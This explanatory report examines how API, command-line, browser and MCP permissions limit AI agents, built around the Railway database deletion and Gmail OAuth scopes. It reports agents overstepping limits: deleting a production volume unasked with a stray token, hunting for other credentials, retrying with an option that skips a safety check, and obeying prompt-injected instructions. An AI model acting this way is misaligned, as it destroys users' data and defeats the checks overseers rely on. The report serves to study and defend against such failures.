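# How interfaces limit what AI agents can do: permissions in APIs, command lines and browsers

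## Interfaces, permissions and granularity

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps. The model itself only produces text, so it needs an interface to do things like delete a file or send an email. An interface is the set of operations through which an agent can observe or change another system. Some interfaces give people finer control over which operations to allow, so people can better limit the damage a mistaken or hijacked agent can do.

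Agents work in a loop. The model proposes an action, written as a command or a structured request, and ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, carries it out. The result returns to the model, which uses it to propose the next action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the agent as the combination of model, harness, environment and the person or institution that delegates the task, because a model's competence does not determine its authority to act. A weak model, for example, may hold broad credentials.

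Five kinds of interface matter here:

- A web API (application programming interface) is a set of operations that a service offers to other programs over the internet, such as creating a calendar event.
- A typed tool is a named function with declared arguments that a server offers to the model, for instance through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for describing such tools.
- A command line accepts typed commands and runs them with the permissions of the account that opened it.
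- A browser gives the agent the pages and buttons that a person would see, often in a session where somebody has already logged in.
- A webhook is a message that an outside service sends when something happens, such as the arrival of a bug report, and that can start an agent.

Structured requests are the easiest to check and control. As Zhu and Cai point out, a typed API call specifies an operation and its arguments, so the service can identify the caller, validate the request and record it. A mouse click specifies only a screen position, so other software has to work out what the click will do.

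### Permissions as pairs

A permission is a rule that allows a given operation on a given resource. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defined a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), an access control framework for agents, represents every permission as a resource and an action, for example all calendar events in 2026 and "write".

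Let N be the set of operation–resource pairs that a task needs, and G the set granted to the agent. The agent can finish the task only if G contains all of N. Excess authority is G minus N, the pairs that the agent has been granted but the task does not need. Permission granularity is how small a set of pairs a single permission can cover, and it determines the smallest G that contains N.

Take a folder of 100 files, and suppose that a program can do two things to each file, overwrite it or delete it. That makes 200 pairs. An agent has to delete one file, so N holds a single pair. What the agent receives depends on the permissions available:

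| Narrowest permission available | Pairs granted | Excess authority |
|---|---|---|
| Write access to the whole folder | 200 | 199 |
| Delete access to the whole folder | 100 | 99 |
| Write access to one file | 2 | 1 |
| Delete access to one file | 1 | 0 |

Even a careful user cannot bring the excess below 199 in the top row. The row is realistic, since "write" covers both modification and deletion in Sharma and Grossman's calendar and file examples, although their framework lets an application define a separate "delete". The count is a crude measure, because one surplus pair that covers a production database, as in the Railway deletion described in the next section, can matter more than 199 pairs that cover scratch files.

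Software that checks permissions usually looks for needed permissions that are missing. AC4A, for example, subtracts what the user has granted from what a call needs, and allows the call if nothing remains. This test shows that the grant covers the call but doesn't measure how much more it covers, so a grant far too wide for the task passes every check without a warning.

Permissions can also be coarse about who holds them. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) observes that access control lists, which record who may use each resource, in practice name user accounts rather than individual running programs. Every program a user starts therefore has all of the account's permissions. If a developer launches an agent from a terminal, the list does not distinguish the agent from the developer. The paper also describes a Unix mechanism with a short, fixed list of permissions,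 one of which allows changing the owner of any file on the system. Because files are constantly created and deleted, a fixed list cannot include a separate permission for each one.

N depends on the agent's plan as well as the task, so a measured excess of zero is always relative to a plan. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent mechanisms, Zhou and Zhang (2026) compare two plans for the same report. One processes approved records on the user's own machine. The other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to a hosted analysis service. The second plan may need every one of its permissions, in which case an optimiser that trims each plan to its exact needs would approve it. They conclude that an agent should first look for an adequate plan that fits within its current grant, and ask for more permissions only if it finds none.

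### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, and agent security still relies on them. One is least privilege, the principle that every program and every user should hold only the permissions needed for the job. In the notation above, G should be as close to N as the system allows. Their main reason was that an accident or error can then damage only what the program could reach. They also gave a practical reason, which is that investigators have fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege.

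Complete mediation requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorised. This applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal running, and it requires a reliable way to identify who made each request. Relying on the stored result of an earlier check is risky, because the permission may have ended since. Complete mediation and least privilege depend on each other, because an agent can exceed a narrow grant through any path that avoids the check, and checking every request restricts the agent little if its grant covers everything.

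Saltzer and Schroeder called the principles warnings rather than absolute rules. A violation is a reason to look harder at the design.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can go wrong when a program has more permission than it needs. It tells a story, which Hardy calls nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

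The compiler needed write access to one file for its statistics, but its licence covered every file in the directory. Hardy's diagnosis goes beyond this excess permission. The compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and had no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. A program is a confused deputy when it holds authority from more than one party and somebody induces it to use one party's authority for another's purpose. Narrowing the licence to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a user could still have overwritten the statistics, which Hardy notes also need protection, by naming that file as the place for debugging output.

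Tymshare tried to fix the problem by adding a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. The condition for opening a file eventually required fourteen logical operators. Each change either allowed more access and opened holes in secure programs, or restricted access and broke working ones. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a resource and authorise its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

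Miller and colleagues gave the name "ambient authority" to authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user", a condition that capabilities remove. They compare it to a world without keys, where doors open for anyone deemed worthy. Unix file permissions work this way. A program presents no credential when it tries to open a file, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. A logged-in browser gives an agent much the same kind of authority. When the agent clicks, the site recognises the user's session, even though nobody has granted permission for that particular task.

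### Why agents strain permissions made for people and scripts

An administrator can in principle determine N for a script before granting any permissions, because the script's calls are written in its code. An agent chooses its calls while it runs, and Zhou and Zhang note that it may discover a resource or pick a different tool only after seeing intermediate results. Whoever grants the permission therefore has to guess N and is tempted to overestimate it.

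People also work in unpredictable ways, and organisations routinely give them more access than any one job requires, but computer permissions are not the only limit on what people do. Saltzer and Schroeder mention contracts, ignorance and barbed wire fences as external mechanisms that can stand in for computer controls. A contract does not bind a language model, and ignorance of an obscure command is a poor safeguard when the model has been trained on the manuals.

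Agents misread tasks, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* shows with incidents from an internal log for the company's coding agent, Claude Code. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", perhaps meaning only the copies on their own machine, and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. In both cases, the agent's permissions allowed much more than the user intended.

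Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which they follow text in a page, file or message as an instruction when they should only read it as data. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes this from accidental damage and worries about it more. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed permission systems, lists the mixing of instructions and data among the unavoidable properties of agents. The problem closely resembles that of Hardy's compiler. A stranger who can't open the user's mailbox writes an instruction on a web page, and the agent, which can open the mailbox, follows it. Agents are more exposed than the compiler because they accept outside input in everything they read, while the compiler accepted it only as a file name.

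Persistence undermines a narrow grant more than any other habit. In another of Anthropic's incidents, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens, the secret strings that a program presents to a service to prove what it may do. In yet another, a safety check stopped a software deployment, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. For the agent, this is ordinary problem-solving, but it expands G from what the user chose to hand over to include any credential the agent can find.

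Anthropic lists one further cause of dangerous actions, a model pursuing a goal of its own, though the company said it was not seeing this in practice when it wrote the post. Whatever the cause, the defence is to block the action. This makes permissions attractive, because nobody needs to know why an agent attempted a deletion in order to refuse it.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) coded 695 publicly reported incidents from two repositories and found 261 in which the system went beyond what the user understood they had delegated. Some of these have little to do with permissions. For example, an image generator lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot, which no access rule would have prevented. The 91 cases in which the system was acting largely on its own are more relevant. In one, a journalist asked an agent to find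 cheap eggs and it bought a dozen for about $31. These figures cover only reported incidents, and Wang and colleagues decline to infer from them how often agents fail in use.

### Four questions for every interface

The interfaces in the following sections have little in common technically. Four questions make them comparable:

1. What is the smallest permission that anyone can express?
2. Who checks it?
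3. What is the default, when nobody has set a permission?
4. Can anyone undo the action?

The folder example shows why the smallest permission a service can grant matters. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a standard well beyond yes-or-no access to a tool or dataset, with permissions as narrow as reading specific rows. Services often cannot grant permissions this narrow.

An enforcement point examines a request and can refuse it. It may be the service, the operating system, the harness or a person, and a limit holds only if the information that defines it reaches that point. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The written policy records both the summary and the recipient, but the system then issues a credential that permits sending mail in general. (OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one program to act for them in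 another service, attaches named permissions called scopes to its tokens.) The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver any message to any recipient.

When a person decides whether to allow an action, the weak point is that person's attention. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Some of those approvals were surely right, so the figure is not an error rate. But it is consistent with an older finding, which Michael and Roesner cite, that users grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

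Saltzer and Schroeder argued that systems should refuse access by default unless somebody has given permission. They reasoned that a wrongful refusal gets fixed because a legitimate user complains, while wrongly allowed access may go unnoticed for as long as nobody misuses it. Defaults can also change while people are using a product. Claude Code used to ask before running commands or modifying files. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 start in a mode where a second model reviews risky actions in the user's place, while enterprise customers still had to opt in.

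Whether anyone can undo an agent's action often depends on how the agent performed it. Wang and colleagues record a case in which Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and recovery largely failed. Deleting the files through the desktop would have needed much the same permission but left them recoverable. Zhou and Zhang explain that revoking a permission can stop future reads, but does not by itself cancel a request that a service has already accepted and cannot recall information from a recipient. *Intelligent AI Delegation* therefore reserves standing permissions for routine, low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse, and would grant access to sensitive systems only for the duration of a task, with human approval where appropriate.

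Even with good answers to all four questions, access control only limits which actions are possible and cannot ensure that the agent chooses the right one. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge this limit in their own system. An agent asked to find a good flight cannot buy one without the user's permission, but once it has permission, it can buy a bad flight and still pass every check. A correctly enforced limit can also reveal more than its author expected. An agent that can read this week's calendar but not next week's can see that a meeting is marked "weekly" and infer where the user will be in seven days.

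## A GraphQL API: the Railway database deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. It kept its database with Railway, which hosts applications for other companies. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted that database with a single request to Railway's API, using a token that PocketOS had created for managing web addresses. Railway's server checked the token and accepted it, so the main questions are how much the token allowed and whether anyone could reverse the deletion.

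The two main accounts come from PocketOS and Railway. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed both Railway and Cursor, the company behind the coding tool. Mahmoud Abdelwahab responded on Railway's behalf shortly afterwards in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

### The deletion, step by step

1. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes before customers see them.
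2. It met a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the disk storage that Railway attaches to a service. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It went looking for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove custom domains through Railway's command-line tool.
4. It used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway the token and the identifier of a volume.
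5. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database, the one that paying customers relied on. Crane says this took nine seconds.

Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. It wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. Crane treats the answer as a confession, but it is weaker evidence than the command itself, because a model asked to explain a past action writes a plausible explanation that may not match what caused it. The guess is consistent with the request, which contained a volume identifier but no environment, so the server could not check whether the volume was in the environment the agent intended. The safety rules were text in the agent's instructions, and no software enforced them.

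Crane and Abdelwahab agree about the request and the stray token, but disagree about whether Railway let customers limit a token's access. Crane says that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning unlimited, and that customers cannot restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer narrower tokens and that this one had account scope, the widest available. He concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

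Their accounts of the backups also conflict. Crane says the backups disappeared with the database because Railway kept them in the same volume, and he quotes a line from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in the dashboard, the website where customers manage their services, and that Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters. Either way, Crane had no recent backup to restore that Saturday, when renters were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers. He spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

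Crane wrote that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab wrote later that Railway had recovered all the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported on 30 April that both Crane and Railway confirmed the restoration. Abdelwahab does not say which copy the data came from, so the recovery doesn't settle the argument about where the backups were.

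### One address for reading and deleting

Railway's API uses GraphQL, a language for writing requests to a service. The service publishes a schema, which lists every operation a client can request and gives a type for every argument and result. Operations that read data are called queries, and those that change it are called mutations. The client writes out the operation and the fields to return, then sends this text to a single address.

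The server checks each request against the schema before running it and rejects malformed ones, such as a request for a field that doesn't exist or one with text where a number belongs. But a production volume's identifier has the same type as a staging volume's, so type checking could not have prevented the agent's mistake. The schema also makes powerful operations easy to discover. Railway lets clients download it, so a program that holds a token for managing domains can look up how to delete a volume.

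Railway's *Public API* documentation suggests a harmless first request that returns the user's name and email address. Here it is beside the agent's request, with the HTTP method (the verb at the start of every web request) and the address in front:

```
POST /graphql/v2   query { me { name email } }
POST /graphql/v2   mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

A firewall or proxy that sees only the method and address cannot tell these apart. It can block both, which cuts the agent off from reading as well, or it can allow both. REST, another common style of web API, normally gives each resource its own address and uses the method to express the kind of operation. If Railway had built its API this way, reading and deleting the volume might look like this:

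```
GET    /volumes/3d2c42fb
DELETE /volumes/3d2c42fb
```

A rule that allows GET requests and refuses DELETE requests would have stopped the agent. Such a rule works only if the service follows the convention of using DELETE for deletions, because a REST API can also delete things in response to a POST.

A filter for GraphQL has to decrypt the request and parse its text. It can't rely on the operation's label, because clients can choose any label, so a request labelled "ListProjects" can contain `volumeDelete`. When Railway refuses a request for lack of permission, it still returns HTTP status 200, the code for success, and puts the refusal in the response body. A log of only methods, addresses and status codes would therefore have identical lines for a refused deletion and a successful one.

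The GraphQL server parses every request anyway, so it is the natural enforcement point.

### Restricting GraphQL to approved operations

One way to restrict a GraphQL server is to give it a list of approved operations. Developers write each operation a program will need, and the server stores the text under an identifier, often a hash of the text. The program sends only the identifier and any values to fill in. The server refuses everything else, including valid GraphQL that isn't on the list.

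For Crane's domain token, the list could have had two entries. In simplified notation:

```
AddDomain:     mutation ($name: String!) { addDomain(service: "booking-site", name: $name) }
RemoveDomain:  mutation ($name: String!) { removeDomain(service: "booking-site", name: $name) }
```

An agent that found this token could still have broken the booking site by removing its domain, but it could not have deleted a volume, because neither entry contains that operation.

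The part beginning with a dollar sign is a variable, a value that the client supplies separately from the query text. Railway recommends variables because they make queries reusable, but each one also widens the permission. In the example, the developer has fixed the service and left only the domain name open. If the service were also a variable, the same two entries would cover every service the token can access. A stored list limits which operations a client can run, but it limits the resources they act on only where its author has written those resources into the entries.

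Automatic persisted queries look similar but don't offer this protection. The server stores whatever query text a client sends the first time, so that later requests can be shorter. A client can therefore add a deletion to the list.

Stored lists suit ordinary programs better than agents. A billing script makes the same few requests every night, while an agent investigating a failed deployment may need a combination of fields that nobody predicted. A developer could allow all queries and restrict only mutations to the stored list. This would keep most of an agent's flexibility, but a query can still expose passwords and keys.

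Railway's token documentation includes no option of this kind. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability* (2026), a customer, brezzy1337, suggested tokens restricted to reading, to creating, or to specific mutations. A company could build its own gateway that holds the Railway token and forwards only approved operations. But the agent at PocketOS went looking for another token, and the gateway wouldn't limit an agent that found one.

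### Did the right token exist?

Abdelwahab claims that "the right scope existed" and that PocketOS simply ended up with the wrong one. Railway offers four kinds of access:

| Kind of access | Resources | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the user's account | Whatever the user may do |
| Workspace token | One workspace, usually a team's | Roughly what an administrator may do |
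| Project token | One environment in one project | Changes and deletions, apparently including volumes |
| OAuth token | Workspaces or projects that the user picks | Viewer, member or administrator level |

The domain job needed two operations, adding a domain and removing one. We can test the claim by checking whether any of the four would have allowed those operations without also allowing volume deletion.

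An account token fails if it belongs to an administrator, as a founder's presumably does. A workspace token also fails. As of November 2026, Railway's *Access groups* page tells customers to treat a workspace token as equivalent to administrator access.

A project token for staging could not have touched production. But if the domains belonged to the production site, Crane would have needed a project token for production, which would also have covered the production volume. The evidence is a customer's report from about September 2026, *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, in which 0xsikipon says that project tokens can create, update and delete volumes but cannot rename them.

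OAuth comes closest. Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* page ties each OAuth scope to a user role, and its *Workspaces* page lists what each role can do. A Member can modify a service's settings, but only an Admin can delete a volume. The list has no separate entry for custom domains, but they appear on a service's settings page, so member-level access probably covers them. A Railway employee told brezzy1337 that OAuth tokens need an administrator scope to delete services, and that this check doesn't apply to personal API tokens.

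A suitable credential probably existed, because Railway (2026) had announced OAuth access in January, three months before the deletion. The detailed pages on roles and scopes date from June and November, however, so the rules in April may have differed. Railway also built this access for outside applications. To get a token, Crane would have had to register an application, approve it on a consent screen and exchange a code for a token that, in Railway's sample response, expires after an hour. Few developers would do this just to change a domain from a terminal.

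According to a reply to mariocodesforfun in *API Token Read Only Access*, account tokens should inherit their owner's role. An easier workaround was therefore to invite a second user, make that user a Member and create the token from that account. The company would have to maintain an account for a person who doesn't exist, because the token page has no setting to limit which operations a token can perform.

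Customers could limit a token by environment or resource, contrary to Crane's claim. He was right that they could not choose which operations a token allowed, at least for the three types they create in the dashboard. A narrower token would have reduced how many databases the agent could delete, but any token that could manage production domains would still have let the agent delete the production database.

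Narrow tokens also have to work, or people will replace them with broad ones. 0xsikipon points out that a deployment script needs a workspace or account token to rename a volume, which defeats the purpose of the project token. Another customer, pascal, had trouble reading data with a project token, and an answer on Railway's forum advised using an account token instead. Pascal later found that the project token did work if the request used a different header and queried the data through the project. Railway apparently hadn't documented either detail.

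### Undo in the dashboard and in the API

At the time of the incident, customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but no grace period for one made by calling `volumeDelete` through the API. The dashboard runs on the same GraphQL API, but its deletions took a different path. In sungkhum's thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a reply on Railway's behalf explains that the dashboard already used a grace period and that the mutation in the PocketOS request did not. Abdelwahab calls that mutation a legacy endpoint.

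Scripts that deploy software need an API to carry out requests immediately, and they cannot answer a prompt such as "are you sure?". The dashboard got the safeguard because people click on the wrong thing. An agent connects the way a script does, but its mistakes are more like a person's.

Railway fixed this within a week. Its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026), published on 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API would also wait 48 hours. In this approach, known as soft deletion, the service marks data as deleted and erases it later. Abdelwahab says Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well. Without the second change, a customer could have restored a volume and found its backups gone.

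Crane had instead asked for a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. That would have prevented the deletion, but it would also have stalled every legitimate script that removes a volume overnight. Soft deletion does not interrupt those scripts, because the request succeeds at once. Its main drawback is two extra days of storage.

Permissions make harmful actions less likely, and undo limits the damage when one happens anyway. Undo is especially useful when an agent needs a dangerous permission to do its job. An agent whose job includes deleting old volumes, for example, needs permission to delete volumes and may still pick the wrong one. With soft deletion, the mistake doesn't permanently destroy the database but causes an outage until somebody restores it.

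However, somebody has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but if an agent deletes a rarely used volume on a Friday evening, the 48 hours end on Sunday evening, before most offices reopen.

Undo also works only for the operations someone has built it for. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error* (July 2026), denseflux described asking an agent, apparently Railway's own, to set up a new application alongside an existing one. The agent gave the new application the address of the production database, and the application overwrote the data. Nobody had deleted a volume, so the 48-hour rule did not apply, and the customer's plan did not include backups. Railway's support bot replied that the company does not restore data after user-initiated actions, including those its agent takes for a user. Denseflux's account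 is the only evidence of what the agent did, but the bot did not dispute it.

### What changed and what did not

Soft deletion changed what happens after a request, but the tokens still gave as much access as before. Abdelwahab promised to revisit the token page so that customers could see how much access each type provides. In August 2026, dimau asked in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to keep an agent away from production data. A forum member, who may not work for Railway, replied that Railway has none. The company's documentation supports this for tokens that customers create in the dashboard, but read-only access did exist through OAuth's viewer scopes, which the reply does not mention. The forum member instead recommended Railway's MCP server and written instructions telling the agent to ask first, although PocketOS's agent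 already had written safety rules when it deleted the database.

A separate security breach in October gave Railway a reason to replace every token at once. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who broke out of the isolation around a software build and stole a credential. Railway had intended the credential only for build tasks, but an internal workflow system accepted it as a trusted client. Much as with the domain token, the server gave broad permissions to a credential meant for a narrow purpose.

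The attacker then decrypted stored variables, which often contain passwords and keys, from up to 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports the estimated bill for AI services. A grace period does not protect against this kind of harm, because the owner can only cancel the stolen key and pay for what has already been bought with it.

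Railway invalidated every user session and token on 21 October. This would have disabled any forgotten token left in a file, like the one at PocketOS. Customers then had to create new tokens, with the same types to choose from as before. Railway's documentation from 22 November still lists account, workspace and project tokens, as well as OAuth, but no read-only token.

### Does the MCP server rule this out?

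Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server instead of the raw API. He writes that the server offers a predefined set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

*Better Rails for Agents*, by De Arkland, lists the seven tools that Railway's hosted server offered in April. They could show the user's identity, list projects and services, create a project, redeploy a service, commit pending changes, and pass a request to Railway's own agent. None accepted GraphQL text, and none was a command to delete a volume. The user also chose which projects to share, and the connection left no token on disk. If PocketOS had managed its domains through this server, the token might never have existed.

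The tool that passes requests to Railway's agent weakens the claim, because it accepts any request in ordinary English. Railway (2026) called it a "natural-language escape hatch". De Arkland says that connected programs can read and update variables. None of the other six tools does this, so Railway's agent presumably does it for them. A connected program is therefore limited only by what Railway's agent can do.

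Abdelwahab says that Railway's agent stages every destructive operation for the user to review. But staged changes can include removing a database, and one of the seven tools commits pending changes. Railway marks that tool as destructive so that the program on the user's side will ask for confirmation, but the program is not required to ask. Neither post shows an agent deleting a database this way, but a fixed list of tools would not prevent it.

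The list has also grown. By December 2026, Railway documented about sixty tools on the hosted server, including one that deletes backups. A separate version that runs on the user's own machine had a tool called `remove_volume`, although Railway had said an earlier local version left out destructive actions by design. The newer local server shows a preview of a destructive action and then requires a second call with `confirm: true`. Crane had asked for a confirmation that agents couldn't complete, but an agent can send this second call too.

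The MCP server also controls only the requests that pass through it. By December, its default setup reused the login that Railway's command-line tool stores on the developer's machine. Railway recommends that tool for anyone who wants "the complete command surface", and an agent that can run commands can use the tool directly. The agent at PocketOS could run commands, including curl, and installing an MCP server would not have removed the old token from the file where it was stored.

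## REST APIs: OAuth scopes in email, calendar and cloud services

In a REST API, the path identifies the resource and the HTTP method expresses the operation. GET reads, POST creates something or starts an action, PUT and PATCH change something, and DELETE removes it. Here are four requests to Gmail's API, where `me` stands for the user who granted access:

```
GET    /gmail/v1/users/me/drafts/r42     read one draft
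POST   /gmail/v1/users/me/drafts         create a draft
POST   /gmail/v1/users/me/drafts/send    send an existing draft
DELETE /gmail/v1/users/me/drafts/r42     delete one draft
```

A proxy can distinguish these four requests by their method and path, unlike requests to Railway's GraphQL API. It needs both because creating a draft and sending one each use POST.

But few users have such a proxy, so what an agent can do with a Gmail account normally depends on the OAuth scopes of its token.

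### How an application gets a token

With OAuth, users don't have to give an application their password. The usual process has five steps:

1. The developer registers the application with the service and receives a client ID that identifies it.
2. The application sends the user's browser to the service's sign-in page, along with its client ID and the scopes it wants.
3. The user signs in and sees a consent screen with a short description of each scope, then approves or refuses.
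4. The service returns a temporary code, which the application exchanges for an access token carrying the approved scopes.
5. The application attaches the token to every API call. The service compares the token's scopes with those that the method accepts, and refuses the call if none match.

*Gmail API "Request had insufficient authentication scopes."*, a post on a Google forum, describes a case in which Gmail refused to send an email and returned error 403, although the file that stored the token listed full access to the mailbox. The list in the file may no longer have matched the scopes Google had attached to the token.

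Google's access tokens last an hour. According to Google's guide to its Gmail MCP server, an application can avoid hourly sign-ins by requesting offline access. It then receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without involving the user. The one-hour limit therefore restricts how long a stolen access token works, but it doesn't end the agent's own access.

### An agent that drafts but never sends

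Suppose a user wants an agent to read incoming mail and draft replies, which the user will check and send. The agent needs two operations, reading a message and creating a draft. Google's list of Gmail scopes, as of June 2026, includes these candidates:

| Scope | Read mail | Create drafts | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gmail.readonly` | Yes | No | No |
| `gmail.send` | No | No | Yes |
| `gmail.compose` | Drafts only | Yes | Yes |
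| `gmail.modify` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `mail.google.com` (full access) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Gmail has no OAuth scope that lets an application create drafts without also letting it send them. Google's *Method: users.drafts.create* lists three scopes that allow an application to create a draft: `gmail.compose`, `gmail.modify` and full access. Google's *Method: users.drafts.send* lists the same three for sending one. The `gmail.send` scope does, however, let an application send mail without being able to read any.

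Another scope, `gmail.insert`, lets an application add messages directly to a mailbox, but probably not as drafts. A March 2025 copy of Google's guide to labels indicates that applications cannot apply the DRAFT label themselves.

The narrowest sufficient grant is therefore `gmail.readonly` plus `gmail.compose`. Its excess authority includes:

- sending any message to any recipient
- changing or deleting drafts that the user wrote
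- reading the whole mailbox and its settings, when the task needs only the messages to be answered

The most serious permission beyond what the agent needs is the ability to send email. An incoming email could contain an injected instruction to forward a password-reset link to a stranger, and if the agent obeyed, Gmail would accept its request. If the agent could only create drafts, the same attack would leave a strange message in the drafts folder, where the user might notice it.

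Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending email. According to Nylas, a company that connects applications to mailboxes, sending a scheduled message from a Microsoft account requires both `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send`. An agent with only `Mail.ReadWrite` should be able to draft replies but not send them. It could still alter existing mail, so the permission allows more than drafting requires.

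A company that uses Gmail could build the missing permission itself, with a proxy that holds the token and forwards only approved requests. The proxy would allow `POST` requests to `/drafts` but not to `/drafts/send`. Listing the allowed requests is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because a proxy that blocked only `/drafts/send` would still let an agent send mail through `/messages/send` or through the separate upload address for `/drafts/send`.

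### Google's approval step

Google has added a similar check to its own Gmail MCP server, which became generally available in November 2026. The server has separate tools for creating a draft and sending a message. Before an agent sends anything, the server has the user's application display an approval form. Administrators can let drafting stay automatic while requiring approval for mail that leaves the organisation (Mynavi News, *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認*, 2026).

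Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the same three scopes for the draft tool, so the tool's token can still send mail. An agent that gets hold of this token can bypass the form by calling the REST API directly.

From 1 February 2027, Google plans to require AI agents to access Workspace through its MCP servers or its command-line tool instead of REST APIs, while conventional applications keep their REST access. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* quotes Google's explanation that it built REST APIs "for human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent."

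Reports differ on how strictly Google will enforce the rule. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) describes "technical enforcement" from that date. Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, reports that agents that keep calling the REST APIs will be limited to the free tier's quotas. If Gerke is right, an agent could still send mail without approval, but in smaller volumes. The rule also depends at least partly on developers' honesty, since they tick a box to declare that a client ID belongs to an agent.

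The agent's own software can also require approval. Anthropic's Claude became able to send Gmail messages in August 2026, and TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* reports that it asks for approval by default. On business plans, administrators decide whether members can turn off the approval requirement.

### MiniScope: choosing the smallest set of scopes

Several sets of scopes may be sufficient for a task. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from Berkeley and IBM that calculates which one to use. The system treats the agent's model and anything that services return as untrusted, since either could be wrong or carry an injected instruction. It relies on the user's decisions and assumes that each service behaves as documented.

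MiniScope uses the service's documentation, which lists the scopes that each API method accepts, to determine which methods each scope allows. Scope B sits above scope A in the hierarchy if B allows every method that A allows, plus others. A's parent is the smallest such B. Scopes that allow exactly the same methods share one position.

A simpler approach would be to find the narrowest scope for each call and request them all. But services often accept several scopes for one method, as Google Calendar does for 24 of its 37, so one scope may cover two calls more cheaply than two separate scopes. MiniScope instead solves an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values. Each scope *v* has a variable *x(v)*, which is 1 if MiniScope requests the scope and 0 if it doesn't:

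```
minimise     the sum of cost(v) · x(v) over all scopes v
subject to   for every call in the plan:
             the sum of x(v) over the scopes that allow it ≥ 1
             x(v) is 0 or 1
```

Zhu and colleagues give each scope a weight based on the number of methods it allows. The objective minimizes the total weight of the requested scopes, and the constraints ensure that at least one of them allows each call. If the user has already granted a scope, MiniScope fixes its variable at 1 and looks for the addition with the lowest total weight.

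Consider the drafting agent again, with a simplified Gmail that has only eight methods:

| Scope | Methods allowed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| `readonly` (r) | List messages, get message, get draft | 3 |
| `compose` (c) | Get draft, create draft, send draft, send message | 4 |
| `modify` (m) | All of the above, plus trash message and change labels | 8 |

The agent plans to get a message and create a draft, so the program is:

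```
minimise     3r + 4c + 8m
subject to   r + m ≥ 1     (get message)
             c + m ≥ 1     (create draft)
```

MiniScope requests `readonly` and `compose` because their combined score of 7 is lower than the score of 8 for `modify`. The agent can still send mail, because MiniScope can choose only from the scopes the service offers.

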